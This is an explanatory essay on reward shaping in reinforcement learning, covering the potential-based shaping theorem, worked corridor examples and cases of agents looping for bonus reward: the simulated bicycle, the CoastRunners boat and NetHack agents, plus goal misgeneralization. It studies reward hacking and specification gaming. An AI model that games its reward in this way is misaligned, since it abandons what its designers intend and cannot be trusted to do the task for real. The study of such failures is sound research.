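# Shaping rewards that agents pursue instead of the intended goal

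## Shaping rewards, potentials and final ends

Reward shaping is a technique in reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which a program learns by trial and error from numerical rewards. To help the program master a hard task, a designer adds extra rewards for progress along the way. *A Unified Framework for Dynamic Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* (Bahrpeyma, 2026) traces the idea to B. F. Skinner's work on conditioning animals in the 1930s. Shaping can make learning much faster, but learners have repeatedly collected the extra rewards without completing the task. In the best-known case, a simulated bicycle rode in circles. Part of what went wrong is mathematical, and a theorem from 1999 describes it exactly. The rest concerns what a trained agent aims for, and whether a reward that the designer meant as a means can become something the agent pursues for its own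 sake.

### Agents, policies and returns

Sutton and Barto's standard textbook, *Reinforcement Learning*, defines its subject as learning "how to map situations to actions" so as to maximise a numerical reward. Nobody tells the learner which actions are right, so it has to try them and see how much reward they bring.

Researchers call the learner an agent and its situation a state. In each state the agent takes an action, which leads, perhaps with some randomness, to a next state and a reward. A policy is the rule, learned or fixed, for choosing an action in each state. The usual formal model, the Markov decision process, consists of the states, the actions, the probabilities of moving from one state to another, the reward for each move, and a discount factor γ between 0 and 1. A reward one step later counts γ times as much as the same reward now.

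A corridor illustrates this, in an example adapted from *Policy invariance under reward transformations* (Klassen, 2016), a lecture on the 1999 theorem. The corridor has four cells in a row, numbered 1 to 4 from left to right, with a goal just beyond cell 4. Each step between cells gives a reward of −1. The step from cell 4 into the goal gives a reward of 100 and ends the episode. An agent that starts in cell 1 and always steps right receives −1, −1, −1 and then 100.

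The return of such a sequence is the sum of its rewards, each multiplied by γ once for every step before it. Without discounting (γ = 1), the walk to the goal has a return of 97. With γ = 0.9, its return is −1 − 0.9 − 0.81 + 72.9, or about 70. An optimal policy has the highest possible expected return from every state, and here that policy is to step right everywhere.

### Why designers add rewards

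An agent that knows nothing will get out of the corridor by chance quite soon, but most tasks of interest are harder. If a task gives a reward only after twenty correct choices in a row, each between two options, an agent choosing at random will see its first reward about once in a million attempts, and until then it has nothing to learn from. Wiewiora (2003), in *Potential-Based Shaping and Q-Value Initialization are Equivalent*, notes that the time needed to find a goal even once can grow exponentially with the number of states and actions when the agent begins with pessimistic estimates. Once the agent gets the reward, it still has to work out which of its earlier actions contributed to it.

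Khabibullaev and Dandekar (2026), in *Policy Invariance Is Not Learning Invariance*, give a small modern example. They trained agents to cross a nine-by-nine grid divided by a line of lava with a single gap. The agents saw only the patch of grid around them and earned a reward only at the far corner. After the early phase of training, the agents trained without shaping seldom died in the lava. When they failed, they mostly ran out of time, and in 88% of those timeouts they had never crossed the lava because they could not find the gap.

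Animal trainers face the same difficulty. Parr (2024), in *Shaping*, gives the example of teaching a dog to fetch its owner's slippers. An owner who waits for the dog to complete the whole task may never get to reward it, so the owner first rewards the dog for going into the closet, then for approaching the slippers, then for picking them up. The equivalent in a computer program is a shaping reward, which the designer adds to the task reward that represents the intended goal.

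The agent maximises the sum of the task reward and the shaping rewards. In a chess example from University of Edinburgh lecture slides, the task reward is +1 for a win and −1 for a loss, and the shaping rewards are 0.1 for capturing a pawn, 0.2 for a bishop and 0.5 for a queen. Capturing eight pawns, two bishops and a queen earns 1.7, more than the reward for winning. An agent that could give checkmate now may therefore earn more by delaying it to capture more pieces.

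Suppose the designer adds a bonus of 3 for every step to the right in the corridor. Each step to the right then gives a total reward of 2, while each step to the left still gives −1, so an agent that shuttles between cells 1 and 2 gains 1 on every round trip. This is a positive reward cycle, a sequence of actions that returns to its starting state with a net gain in reward. Without discounting, an agent that shuttles for long enough collects more reward than it would by reaching the goal.

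### The potential-based theorem

Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, worked out which shaping rewards are free of this danger in every environment. Give each state s a score Φ(s), called its potential; a natural choice is a number that rises as the goal gets nearer. For a move from state s to state s′ by action a, let the shaping reward be the discounted change in potential:

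F(s, a, s′) = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

The theorem is that adding F to any task reward R leaves the set of optimal policies unchanged. This holds for any bounded, fixed potential, good or bad.

The proof takes a few lines. Write Q*(s, a) for the expected return of taking action a in state s and acting optimally from then on. These values satisfy the Bellman equation, according to which the value of an action is the reward it brings at once plus the discounted value of the best action available next (E stands for the average over possible next states):

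Q*(s, a) = E[ R(s, a, s′) + γ max Q*(s′, a′) ]

The maximum runs over the next action a′. Now subtract Φ(s) from both sides. Inside the brackets, also add γΦ(s′) and take it away again, which changes nothing:

Q*(s, a) − Φ(s) = E[ R(s, a, s′) + γΦ(s′) − Φ(s) + γ max (Q*(s′, a′) − Φ(s′)) ]

The terms γΦ(s′) − Φ(s) are the shaping reward F. If Q̂(s, a) abbreviates Q*(s, a) − Φ(s), the line reads:

Q̂(s, a) = E[ R(s, a, s′) + F(s, a, s′) + γ max Q̂(s′, a′) ]

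That is the Bellman equation for the shaped task. With γ below 1 it has only one solution, so Q̂ gives the true action values under shaping. Shaping therefore lowers the value of every action in state s by the same amount, Φ(s), so the best action stays the same. Klassen adds that the same shift applies to the values of any policy, so a nearly optimal policy for the shaped task is also nearly optimal for the original one.

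Suppose the four cells of the corridor have potentials of 0, 3, 6 and 9. Without discounting, a step right still earns its bonus of 3, but a step left now brings an extra penalty of 3. The shaping rewards around the loop therefore sum to zero, leaving only the usual penalties for the two steps. The same cancellation happens in the discounted sum of shaping rewards along any path of T steps. Each intermediate state's potential is added on arrival and subtracted on departure, so the sum is γ^T Φ(last state) − Φ(first state). *Calculus on MDPs* (Jenner, van Hoof and Gleave, 2022) develops the comparison with physics that the word "potential" suggests. The energy needed to climb a hill depends on where the climb starts and ends, not on the path between.

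For a cycle of L steps that starts and ends in state s₀, the discounted sum of shaping rewards is (γ^L − 1)Φ(s₀), which is zero only if γ = 1 or Φ(s₀) = 0. Retellings often get this wrong, and Bahrpeyma calls the claim that a cycle generates no shaping reward too strong. If the potential is negative, as it is when a designer uses minus the distance to the goal, the agent makes a small gain on every lap. Looping still doesn't increase the total shaping reward. In a task that goes on indefinitely, any policy collects a total of −Φ(s₀) from s₀ onwards. An agent that first runs a lap collects (γ^L − 1)Φ(s₀), and then the same −Φ(s₀), discounted by γ^L because it comes L steps later. The two amounts add up to −Φ(s₀), because the discounting cancels whatever the lap earned.

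Wiewiora showed that potential-based shaping works like a change to an agent's initial value estimates in Q-learning, a method that keeps a running estimate of each action's value. If one agent receives the shaping rewards and another receives none but starts with estimates higher by Φ(s) in each state, the same experience leads both to make identical corrections to their estimates. They also behave identically under nearly all the usual ways of choosing actions. Potential-based shaping is thus an initial guess about which states are promising, and the agent can correct it through experience. The best possible guess is the true optimal value of each state, which would leave almost nothing to learn.

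### The converse

Ng and colleagues also proved a converse result, which is easy to overinterpret. According to the lecture notes *Inverse RL*, if a shaping term is not potential-based, then there exist transition probabilities and a task reward for which no policy that is optimal with the shaping is optimal without it. Because the environment is chosen after the shaping term, the result does not show that the term does damage in every environment.

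Jenner and colleagues show that a shaping term whose total never depends on the route taken must be potential-based. Any other shaping term therefore gives a larger total along some route A than along some route B from the same starting state. One can then design an environment where the agent must choose between A and B, and where the task reward favors B by less than the shaping favors A, so the shaped agent takes A even though B is better for the task.

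The original proof of the converse assumes a designer who knows nothing about how the environment works. Real designers usually know something, for instance that the agent moves on a grid and cannot jump across it. Jenner and colleagues extended the result to many cases of such partial knowledge. Roughly, suppose that wherever two next states are possible, the agent may, as far as the designer knows, be able to choose between them. Then potential-based shaping is still the only additive kind that is safe in every environment the designer has not ruled out.

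A bonus that is not potential-based does not always do harm. In the corridor, the plain bonus of 3 for stepping right is not potential-based, and without discounting it makes endless shuttling worth more than reaching the goal. With γ = 0.99, shuttling from cell 1 is worth about 51 and walking directly to the goal about 103, so the best policy is still to go to the goal. With γ = 0.999, shuttling is worth about 501 and the walk about 106. The two are equal when γ is near 0.995. A positive reward cycle is therefore a warning sign, but whether it defeats the task depends on the sizes of the rewards and how heavily the agent discounts future rewards.

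*When LLM Reward Design Fails* (2026) contrasts a bonus that the agent can earn only once, on reaching a milestone, with one that it earns at every step. The one-time bonus can still lead the agent to take a worse route, but the agent cannot accumulate it. The repeated bonus can favour longer episodes and a delayed finish. Bahrpeyma also describes later methods that let a designer give other forms of bonus and subtract them in full before the episode ends, which preserves the optimal policies under further conditions.

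### Endings, and the limits of the guarantee

The theorem's guarantee can fail when episodes end. Summing the shaping rewards along a path leaves the term γ^T Φ(last state), which depends on what the agent does if different actions lead to different endings. *Reward Shaping in Episodic Reinforcement Learning* (Grześ, 2017) gives an example with two terminal states. The first has a reward of 0 and a potential of 1,000, and the second has a reward of 100 and a potential of 10. From a state with zero potential, the shaped reward is 1,000γ for entering the first and 100 + 10γ for entering the second, so the agent prefers the wrong ending for any γ above 10/99. Grześ proposes setting the potential to zero wherever an episode ends, including where a time limit cuts it short. In the undiscounted corridor, this makes the shaping reward on the final step −9, which cancels the three bonuses of 3 that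 the agent earned on the way.

Even when the designer gets this right, the guarantee covers only the optimal policies, not how quickly an agent finds one or whether it ever does. *Policy-Invariant Reward Shaping from LLM Feedback* (2026) notes that a bad potential can slow learning arbitrarily. In the grid experiments, Khabibullaev and Dandekar gave some agents a one-sided bonus that rewarded approaching the goal without penalising retreat. Going back and forth between two neighbouring cells for ever was worth about 2.0 in discounted reward, while reaching the goal was worth at most 1. None of the 20 runs with this bonus learned the task. Agents given a proper potential based on the same straight-line distance reached the goal in 61% of final tests on the lava grid, and in 97% on an easier grid with a wall in place of the lava.

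So the form of the bonus determined whether the agents learned anything. But agents with no shaping scored 76% and 100%, so the straight-line potential was no help. A potential based on the shortest walkable path did help on the lava grid, raising success to 93%. On the wall grid, however, when the agents saw a smaller patch of their surroundings, 3 of 10 runs with this potential got stuck in loops and never learned. No unshaped run failed this way. Khabibullaev and Dandekar tested one explanation, a small per-step bonus that discounting creates when potentials are negative, but reversing that bonus did not stop the loops, and the cause is still unknown.

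Setting the potential to zero at the end of an episode also had a drawback. When the potentials everywhere else are negative, stepping into lava earns an immediate bonus. With the wider view, deaths in early training rose from 22.5% of episodes without shaping to 53.3% with the straight-line potential. The optimal policy still avoids lava, because an episode that ends there collects the same total shaping reward as one that ends at the goal, and only the goal gives the task reward. The agents learned this only after many deaths. These are two small tasks with ten runs per condition, so the exact rates mean little for other tasks, but the results show that an agent can loop even when the reward gives it no incentive to.

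### What the agent is after

Sutton and Barto recall that their work began with the idea of "a learning system that wants something". The theorem leaves open what that something is. Here an old distinction helps. A final end is something pursued for its own sake; an instrumental end is pursued only for what it leads to. A commuter who takes the 8.15 train to reach the office has the train as an instrumental end, and if the office moves next door the commuter stops going to the station. A railway enthusiast on the same train may keep riding it. On an ordinary working day nobody could tell the two apart by watching them board. (Philosophers disagree about what it takes to have a desire at all, but one can draw this distinction without settling that.)

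A designer means a shaping reward to mark an instrumental end, but the training procedure doesn't record that intention, because the agent learns from the sum of the shaping reward and the reward for the goal. The learning objective, which the training procedure maximises, can therefore differ from the task objective, which is what the designer wants done. An agent that shuttles in the corridor at γ = 0.999 fails at the task objective but maximises the learning objective. A bonus that is not potential-based counts in the learning objective in the same way as the reward for the goal. If Wiewiora's equivalence is a fair guide, a potential-based bonus works more like a belief about what leads to the goal.

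The learning objective still describes only the training, not the trained agent. Suppose a designer paints cell 3 of the corridor green and gives the agent a bonus for every visit, and the trained agent keeps going back there. It could be pursuing any of three goals.

The agent may be pursuing the reward signal, the number itself. The green cell is then only a means, and any other source of the same number would serve, including tampering with the counter. Or the agent may be pursuing the rewarded feature, the thing in the world that earned the reward. In that case it seeks out the green cell itself, and the reward signal was only how it learned to do so. Or it may have only a reinforced policy, a set of habits that training strengthened, such as stepping right when in cell 2, with no internal representation of greenness or reward.

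The answer may also depend on where one draws the boundary of the agent. A comment on *reward is not enough*, a post on the forum LessWrong, describes a system in which one part plans using its current model of what is rewarding, while another part keeps correcting that model against the actual reward. The planning part alone looks like an agent with its own goals, while the whole system looks like an agent that maximises reward.

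During training, the green paint, the reward and the habit all occur together, so the three candidates fit the behaviour equally well. Telling them apart requires breaking this arrangement. In any case, one can ask what happens when the reward stops, when the feature is separated from the reward, and when the feature no longer leads to the goal.

If the agent is still learning when the reward stops, and it was pursuing the reward signal, it has reason to leave the green cell as soon as it registers the loss. If it was acting from habit, the behavior should fade only as fast as further training weakens the habit. If learning has ended and the agent does not observe its reward, staying in the cell is weak evidence for any explanation, because the agent cannot detect the change.

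A more informative test separates the feature from the reward. The experimenter moves the green paint to cell 1 and the reward to cell 2, and lets the agent discover both changes. An agent that then heads for cell 2 is pursuing the reward, and one that heads for cell 1 is pursuing the paint. An agent that still goes to cell 3 is probably acting out of habit.

To answer the remaining question, we withdraw the bonus and open a door from cell 1 straight to the goal, so that the green cell is no longer on the way to anything. If the green cell was an instrumental end, a means of reaching the goal, the agent will use the door once it knows about it. If the agent still goes to the green cell, that could be a final end or a habit, and we need the other two questions to decide which.

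## The bicycle that rode in circles

In the late 1990s, Jette Randløv and Preben Alstrøm set out to train a program to ride a simulated bicycle. Randløv was a doctoral student at the Niels Bohr Institute in Copenhagen, where Alstrøm supervised the reinforcement learning group. In *Learning to Drive a Bicycle Using Reinforcement Learning and Shaping*, Randløv and Alstrøm (1998) point out that riding to a particular place is harder than it may seem, because the agent must keep the bicycle upright while steering towards the goal.

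### Learning to stay upright

The agent first learned to balance, a stage Randløv (1998) described in *Hvordan lærer man en computer at køre på cykel?* ("How do you teach a computer to ride a bicycle?") for the Danish physics magazine KVANT. At each time step the agent received five numbers: the angle, speed and acceleration of the bicycle's lean, and the angle and speed of the handlebars' turn. It then chose how hard to twist the handlebars and how far to shift the centre of mass to one side, as a cyclist does by leaning.

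The simulated bicycle had a vertical front fork, which simplified the equations but made the agent's task harder. *Path Following and Stabilisation of a Bicycle Model using a Reinforcement Learning* (2024), a later study, notes that the model also has no trail, a feature of the steering geometry that helps a real bicycle stay upright at speed.

Randløv's *Learning Macro-Actions in Reinforcement Learning* describes the balancing task in more detail. The agent could choose from nine combinations of twist and shift. The reward was −1 when the bicycle fell and 0 at every other step. To pass, the agent had to stay up for 1,000 seconds, during which it covered 2.8 kilometres at about 10 kilometres an hour. In the run that the KVANT article illustrates, the longest of the first 151 rides was 7 metres. Across 40 agents, learning took an average of about 500 falls.

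The learning method was Sarsa(λ). It keeps an estimate Q(s, a) of the return from taking each action a in each state s, and it generally favours actions with high estimates. Suppose the agent takes action a in state s, receives the reward r, arrives in state s′ and picks the action a′. (State, action, reward, state, action: hence the name.) It then computes the error in its old estimate:

δ = r + γQ(s′, a′) − Q(s, a)

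If the step went better than the estimate implied, δ is positive and the agent raises Q(s, a) by a fraction of δ. If the step went worse, the agent lowers Q(s, a).

The last action before a fall is often not the one that caused it. Randløv gives the example of an agent that turns the handlebars a little one way, then the other, then back, and is then penalised because the bicycle falls over. The penalty doesn't identify which of the three turns helped and which made things worse. Sarsa(λ) deals with this roughly, by keeping a fading trace of each recent choice and correcting each one in proportion to its trace. With the settings for the balancing task, γ = 0.99 and λ = 0.95, a trace halves about every eleven steps.

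### The circles

For the ride to the goal, Randløv and Alstrøm at first gave the agent a shaping reward for driving towards the goal and no penalty for driving away from it. In their account, which Klassen quotes, the agent drove in circles with a radius of 20 to 50 metres around the starting point, and "such behavior was actually rewarded by the reinforcement function". The bicycle spent about half of each lap approaching the goal, which earned the bonus, and the other half moving away, which was not penalised. At the speed of the balancing task, a lap takes between 45 seconds and two minutes, and the bicycle needs to lean only one or two degrees.

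Circling was probably not the best policy available under this reward. A bicycle that heads straight for the goal earns the bonus all the time, while a circling one earns it about half the time. If the bonus is proportional to the distance gained, circling does even worse, because each lap gains one diameter for every 3.14 diameters ridden. So a straight ride earns more than a circle until the bicycle gets close to the goal. An agent that maximised its reward would have to choose between finishing and going round again only at that point.

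The agent most likely circled at the start because riding in a gentle curve is an easy way to stay upright, and riding straight was evidently difficult for these agents. Cook (2004), in *It Takes Two Neurons To Ride a Bicycle*, complains that a reinforcement learning approach, almost certainly this one, took 1,700 practice rides and still could not ride in a straight line. The agents that learned only to balance seem to have curved as well. Randløv's map of every ride in one run measures three quarters of a kilometre from top to bottom, although by the end the agent could ride for nearly three kilometres, so the longest rides probably curled back on themselves. The agent may therefore have started circling in the balancing stage, so that the bonus rewarded something it already did.

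This leaves some doubt about how much of the failure was due to the reward. In *Expressing Arbitrary Reward Functions as Potential-Based Advice*, Harutyunyan, Devlin and colleagues used a task that required no balancing. Their agent moved around a 20-by-20 grid, from the top left corner to a goal at the bottom right. It earned a bonus of 1 for every move right or down, with no penalty for moving left or up. An episode ended at the goal or after 10,000 steps. Over 50 runs of 100 episodes each, the agent with this bonus got worse with practice because it learned that it could keep collecting the bonus by moving back and forth.

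Steering is trivial on a grid, so the reward itself must be the cause here. With the discount factor of 0.99 used here, an agent next to the goal can earn almost 50 by stepping back and forth forever. If the reward for reaching the goal is much smaller than that, the agent earns more by never finishing.

The same group also tried a one-sided bonus on the task of balancing a pole on a moving cart. They rewarded the agent for pushing the cart in the direction the pole was leaning, and this bonus did much less damage. Harutyunyan and colleagues explain that a positive reward cycle can be useful when the task is to keep going for as long as possible. The bonus was still slightly wrong, because ideal performance no longer earned the most reward. An agent that held the pole perfectly upright would have received no bonus at all.

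### What a loop is worth

In the four-cell corridor, with its plain bonus of 3 for each step to the right, one can work out exactly when looping pays. An agent that shuttles between cells 1 and 2 receives 2, −1, 2, −1 and so on. Its return is

2 − γ + 2γ² − γ³ + … = (2 − γ)(1 + γ² + γ⁴ + …) = (2 − γ)/(1 − γ²)

An agent that walks to the goal receives 2 three times and then 100, for a return of

2 + 2γ + 2γ² + 100γ³

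At γ = 0.99 the walk is worth about twice as much as the loop, but at γ = 0.996 the loop is worth about 126 and the walk about 105. Raising the discount factor by 0.006, which a designer might do without much thought, is enough to stop the agent from ever finishing.

An agent can also walk to cell 4, collecting 2 on each of the three steps, and then shuttle between cells 4 and 3. At γ = 0.996 this is worth about 129, slightly more than shuttling at the start. The policy that maximises the shaped reward therefore walks to the cell next to the goal and turns back. A learner that loops around its starting point, as the bicycle did, gets less shaped reward than it could.

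The bonus of 3 for a step right and nothing for a step left can also be split into two parts. The first gives 1.5 for a step right and −1.5 for a step left, and the second gives 1.5 for a step in either direction. Without discounting, the first part cancels over any round trip. The second part rewards the agent for every step it takes before it arrives. This reward exceeds the penalty of 1 per step, which was the agent's only reason to hurry, so the agent gains an average of 0.5 per step by going back and forth in the corridor. If the bonus for a step right had been less than 2, the second part would have been smaller than the penalty, and the undiscounted agent would still have done best to finish.

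This also explains the cart and pole. Rewarding an agent for lasting longer is harmful when the agent should finish the task, but fairly harmless when the goal is to keep going, as it is in balancing a pole.

### Repairing the reward

Randløv and Alstrøm's explanation was that they had not punished the agent for driving away, and the fix is to add that punishment. In the corridor, a penalty of 3 for each step left makes the bonus potential-based. A step left then gives a total reward of −4 and a step right still gives +2, so a round trip loses 2 instead of gaining 1.

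For the bicycle, the equivalent is to subtract as much reward for each metre the agent moves away from the goal as it gets for each metre it moves closer. A full lap ends as far from the goal as it began, so it earns no net reward, apart from the effects of discounting. A straight ride to the goal still earns the full reward.

The agent eventually learned to ride to the goal. Harutyunyan and colleagues describe the published method as a hierarchy of reward signals, which Randløv and Alstrøm used to try to keep the extra rewards separate from the base task. According to *Path Following and Stabilisation of a Bicycle Model using a Reinforcement Learning*, newer learning algorithms later let a single agent steer a similar bicycle to its target without falling and without shaping.

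Cook had meanwhile hand-built a controller that could steer a bicycle with only two artificial neurons. The first turns the error in the bicycle's heading into a desired lean, and the second turns the desired lean into a push on the handlebars. Shaping thus seemed necessary in 1998 in large part because the learning methods of the time were weak. A designer with a better learner could have left out the bonus and avoided the risk.

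### The soccer robot

Writers often pair the bicycle with a story about a soccer-playing robot. Its designer rewards it for touching the ball, since possession matters in soccer, and the robot learns to stand beside the ball and vibrate, touching it as often as possible. They usually cite the 1999 paper by Ng and colleagues, who trace several well-known "bugs" of this kind to rewards that are not potential-based. People who retell the story attribute the robot to David Andre and Astro Teller, who built a team for the simulated league of the 1998 RoboCup, a robot soccer competition.

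*Evolving Team Darwin United* (Andre and Teller, 1999) does not mention a vibrating robot. The robot may have appeared in an early attempt that Andre and Teller described to colleagues but never wrote up. Without a record of the reward or the training, the story is an anecdote. It is plausible, though, because rewarding each touch creates a reward cycle, just as rewarding each step to the right does.

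Andre and Teller do describe a scoring system that limits this danger. They used genetic programming, in which a computer generates many programs, keeps the ones that score best, and recombines and alters their code to make the next generation. Scoring only wins would have given the early teams nothing to improve on, so Andre and Teller scored six things, in order of increasing importance: getting near the ball, kicking it, keeping it out of one's own half, being "alive" (turning and running at least once during the game), scoring goals, and winning. They scaled the scores so that each item outweighed all the earlier ones combined. Kicking, for instance, could change the total by only about a hundredth of a point, while a goal was worth a whole point.

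Under this system, a robot that vibrated beside the ball for the entire game would gain less than a robot that scored once. Andre and Teller stress that once a team had learned to score against an opponent, the smaller rewards had no appreciable effect on its total. This safeguard differs from a potential, which makes the rewards from a detour cancel out. The ordered list lets the agent keep the small rewards but caps them too low to compete with the reward for scoring.

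The cap is weaker in the early generations because, until a team scores, survival depends on the small items, and a team whose players just stay close to the ball might do well. Andre and Teller reduced this problem in two other ways. They gave the first generation some crude ready-made routines for running to the ball and kicking it, which had taken about two hours to write. They also made every team start on an empty field, where it had to score within 30 seconds. A team that failed played no further games and received the worst possible score for each of them. Teams that passed then played against a row of stationary "kicking posts", then the 1997 champions, then one another. At the competition, the evolved team won one game, lost one and drew one, and finished in the middle of the rankings.

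### What the bicycle was after

In the KVANT article, Randløv imagines an agent that controls a factory machine and receives the machine's temperature as one of its inputs. When the temperature gets too high, the agent does things that have lowered it in the past. But she writes that the agent is indifferent to the temperature itself, which matters to it only because it has found that very high temperatures bring a penalty.

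Applied to the bicycle, the remark implies that reaching the goal, facing it, and riding in circles mattered to the agent only for the reward each brought. If so, the agent never abandoned the destination, because the destination had only ever been a possible source of reward. Randløv writes in the same article that the designer sets the rewards so that an agent which maximises them will solve the task. The first reward for riding to the goal did not reliably meet that condition.

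Her remark is convincing about the temperature, but it is less clear that the agent cares about the penalty. In the balancing experiments, the agent learned a table of numbers, one for each action in each state. When the task includes a destination, the bicycle's position relative to it is another input that helps select a row of the table, but nothing in the table marks the destination as a place to reach. The reward appears only in the formula for δ, which adjusts the numbers during training, and is not an input.

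Of the three candidates, the reinforced policy fits the bicycle best, because training strengthened a way of steering and the agent steered that way. The numbers in its table are estimates of future reward, so the table is only about reward, but the agent can do very little with that information. It cannot compare the bonus with a source of reward it has not tried, and if the bonus ends, it can respond only by riding on while the errors accumulate. "Indifferent to the temperature" describes the trained agent well enough, whereas "concerned about the penalty" describes the rule that trained it. An agent that had learned to reach the goal would have had the same kind of table with different numbers, so there would be no more reason to say that it wanted to get there.

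Experiments could in principle challenge this reading, but circling is an awkward behaviour to test. If the experimenter removes the bonus and lets the agent keep learning, falling still carries a penalty of 1 and circling is still a good way to avoid it, so the agent might keep circling for a reason unrelated to the bonus. If the experimenter instead reverses the bonus and rewards riding away from the goal, the agent gets about as much reward as before from the same circle, because half of every lap leads away from the goal.

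## The racing boat that never finished

The bicycle may have circled partly because riding straight was hard. A racing boat that OpenAI trained in 2016 also went in circles, and this is easier to attribute to the reward because OpenAI compared what the boat scored by circling with what it could have scored by finishing.

Jack Clark and Dario Amodei describe the experiment in OpenAI's *Faulty reward functions in the wild* (2016). The agent steered a boat in CoastRunners, a browser game. (Later accounts, such as *AI Finds A Way* by Dharna, Lu and colleagues (2026) and Broadview Press's *Case Study* (2025), mistakenly call it an Atari game.) Most players try to finish the course quickly and ahead of the other boats, but the game gives points only for hitting targets along the route, not for progress around the course. OpenAI used the score as the reward, assuming it would reflect success in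 the race.

The agent found an isolated lagoon where it could turn in a wide circle and knock over three targets, timing each lap to hit them just as they reappeared. It repeatedly caught fire, crashed into other boats and went the wrong way along the track. It still scored about 20% more on average than human players, and more than a boat could score by completing the course normally.

The comparison with finishing is more informative than the comparison with human players. The humans may have been trying to win the race, so their scores may be a poor measure of how many points were available. But if the loop earns more than finishing, training an agent on the score favors looping, however the humans played.

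The layout of the course mattered too. Dharna and colleagues point out that rewarding a player for collecting items along a path seems a reasonable way to keep them on it, but becomes a trap if the items reappear. The boat might have raced under the same scoring rule if the course had lacked a lagoon or the targets had been in slightly different places.

### Were the targets a shaping reward?

In the DeepMind article *Specification gaming*, Krakovna, Uesato and colleagues (2020) describe the targets as a shaping reward that changed the optimal policy. That label doesn't quite fit, because a shaping reward supplements a task reward, and the score was the boat's only reward. *Defining and Characterizing Reward Gaming* more accurately lists the boat as a case of optimising a proxy, a measurable stand-in for what the designer wants.

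The targets did act as a shaping reward, though, because they lie along the route and collecting them usually takes a player forward. *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2025) cites the boat as a case where the reward covers the means as well as the end. One could therefore treat CoastRunners as a shaped task whose task reward is zero everywhere.

On that reading, making the bonus potential-based would not have fixed the reward without also adding a reward for finishing. If the task reward is always zero, every policy is optimal, and potential-based shaping keeps it that way. Finishing, circling and sitting at the starting line would all be equally good.

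### Did the boat abandon the race?

The boat can seem to have abandoned the race to collect points, and OpenAI comes close to saying this when it describes an agent "prioritizing the acquisition of reward signals above other measures of success". The AI Incident Database's *Incident 65* gives the case two labels. One is "Specification", meaning that the system's behaviour did not match its designers' true intentions. The other, which a machine assigned, is AI "pursuing its own goals in conflict with human goals or values".

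The objection is that an agent can only abandon a goal it once had. The designers wanted the agent to finish the race, but the learning objective counted only points. A person who opens CoastRunners already knows what a race is and treats the targets as extras. Nothing in the agent's training made that distinction, so it never had the goal of finishing. It was trained only to score points, and it did that well.

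In *Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving*, Knox, Allievi and colleagues (2021) object on similar grounds to the terms "reward hacking" and "specification gaming", which they say "implicitly and unfairly blame the agent for correctly optimizing a flawed utility function". Krakovna and colleagues even consider such behaviour a good sign when testing a learning algorithm, since the algorithm has found a new way to achieve the objective it was given. They attribute the failure to the task specification.

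Dharna and colleagues make the same defense of the agents in a 2021 contest on NetHack, a dungeon game. The player's goal is to fetch an amulet from the bottom of the dungeon and return to the surface. Agents achieve this too rarely to learn from it, so they commonly train on the game score instead. Many high-scoring agents stayed on the early levels and killed monsters. Dharna and colleagues write that the agents had no information that anyone disapproved of this.

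In *AI Safety Gridworlds*, Leike, Martic and colleagues (2017) deliberately judged agents by a standard the agents could not see. The agent receives a reward in each small test environment, but in some environments a hidden performance score measures something different. The researchers accept that this can seem unfair and that the poor results are "not the fault of the agents". But because any reward may contain mistakes, they want agents that follow its spirit rather than its letter. That is reasonable to ask of people who design agents, but it doesn't show that the boat neglected a goal, because the boat had no means of working out what its designers intended.

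### Three explanations for a loop

The defence of the boat holds only if circling was a good way to earn the reward. Watching an agent circle cannot establish this, because the loop may be the best policy under the reward, a poor policy in which learning got stuck, or a habit carried over from earlier training. The first step in telling these apart is to compare the loop's return with those of other policies.

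In an invented race that lasts at most 120 seconds, each target is worth 10 points, with no discounting. The course takes 60 seconds and has 15 targets, and crossing the finish line ends the race. After 20 seconds and five targets, the boat passes a lagoon. There it can hit three targets in a 10-second lap, and they reappear in time for the next lap. The table gives the total points for three policies, first with targets alone and then with an extra 500 points for finishing.

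| Policy | Targets only | With 500 for finishing |
|---|---|---|
| Go straight to the finish | 150 | 650 |
| Circle until time runs out | 350 | 350 |
| Circle for a minute, then finish | 330 | 830 |

When only targets earn reward, circling until time runs out earns the most. An agent that does so has learned its task well, and further training will only make it better at circling. OpenAI's comparison puts CoastRunners in or near this category. The boat's loop earned more than finishing, but the comparison doesn't prove that it was the best possible policy, since a boat that crashed less might have scored more. Hesse, Schulman and colleagues also report in *Retro Contest* that OpenAI could not get good results from Universe, the software behind the boat experiment, partly because it read the state of the game unreliably from the screen.

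With the extra 500 points, circling earns 350 and finishing earns 650. An agent that still circles is now earning less reward than it could, probably for one of two reasons. It may have found the lagoon first and settled into circling there, so it never reached the finish line and never received the 500 points. Or it may have trained on targets alone before the designer added the 500 points, and kept its old behaviour.

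To find out which, the designer can train new agents with the 500 points in place from the start. If they also end up in the lagoon, the task is hard to learn, but if they finish, the old agent's loop probably came from its earlier training. The two causes can overlap, because an agent that keeps learning but cannot unlearn an old habit is also stuck.

Knox and colleagues describe how a self-driving car could get stuck. If the penalty for collisions is large, a car that still drives badly earns more reward by staying parked than by driving. It may then never move, even though driving well would earn the most. This can look like a fault in the reward, so it is important to compare the returns from staying parked and driving well.

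The clearest cases of carried-over behaviour come from agents with a correct reward. In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2021), an agent in a video game received a reward of 10 for reaching a coin and nothing for anything else. During training, the coin was at the end of the level. When the experimenters moved it elsewhere, the agent often missed it and ran skilfully to the end of the level. Varying the coin's position more during training made this less common.

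In *Goal Misgeneralization*, Shah, Varma and colleagues (2022) studied an agent that had learned to visit coloured spheres in the right order by following an expert bot. When they replaced the expert with a bot that visited the spheres in the wrong order, the agent followed it and repeatedly collected negative rewards, although it could observe them. The agent still made its way around obstacles, so it had not simply stopped working. When the researchers instead turned its view upside down, it got stuck in one place and did nothing coherent.

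The reward was right in both experiments, so a designer who rewrote it would be fixing the wrong thing. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) notes that a faulty reward and a wrongly generalised goal can also occur together.

A loop can also earn the same reward as the intended behaviour. Leike and colleagues built a miniature boat race in which the agent earns a reward of 3 for entering certain tiles in a clockwise direction. Stepping back and forth on one of these tiles earns as much as sailing round the track, so the reward gives the agent no reason to race. They trained agents with two learning algorithms, and both kinds earned high rewards by stepping back and forth.

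### How small a mistake is enough

A small reward for the means to a goal can make the worst policy score best. In an example from Marklund and colleagues, an agent waits in an ordinary state until it gets a chance to move to an intermediate state. Passing through the intermediate state gives a reward of −1 and leads to the goal, after which the agent returns to the ordinary state.

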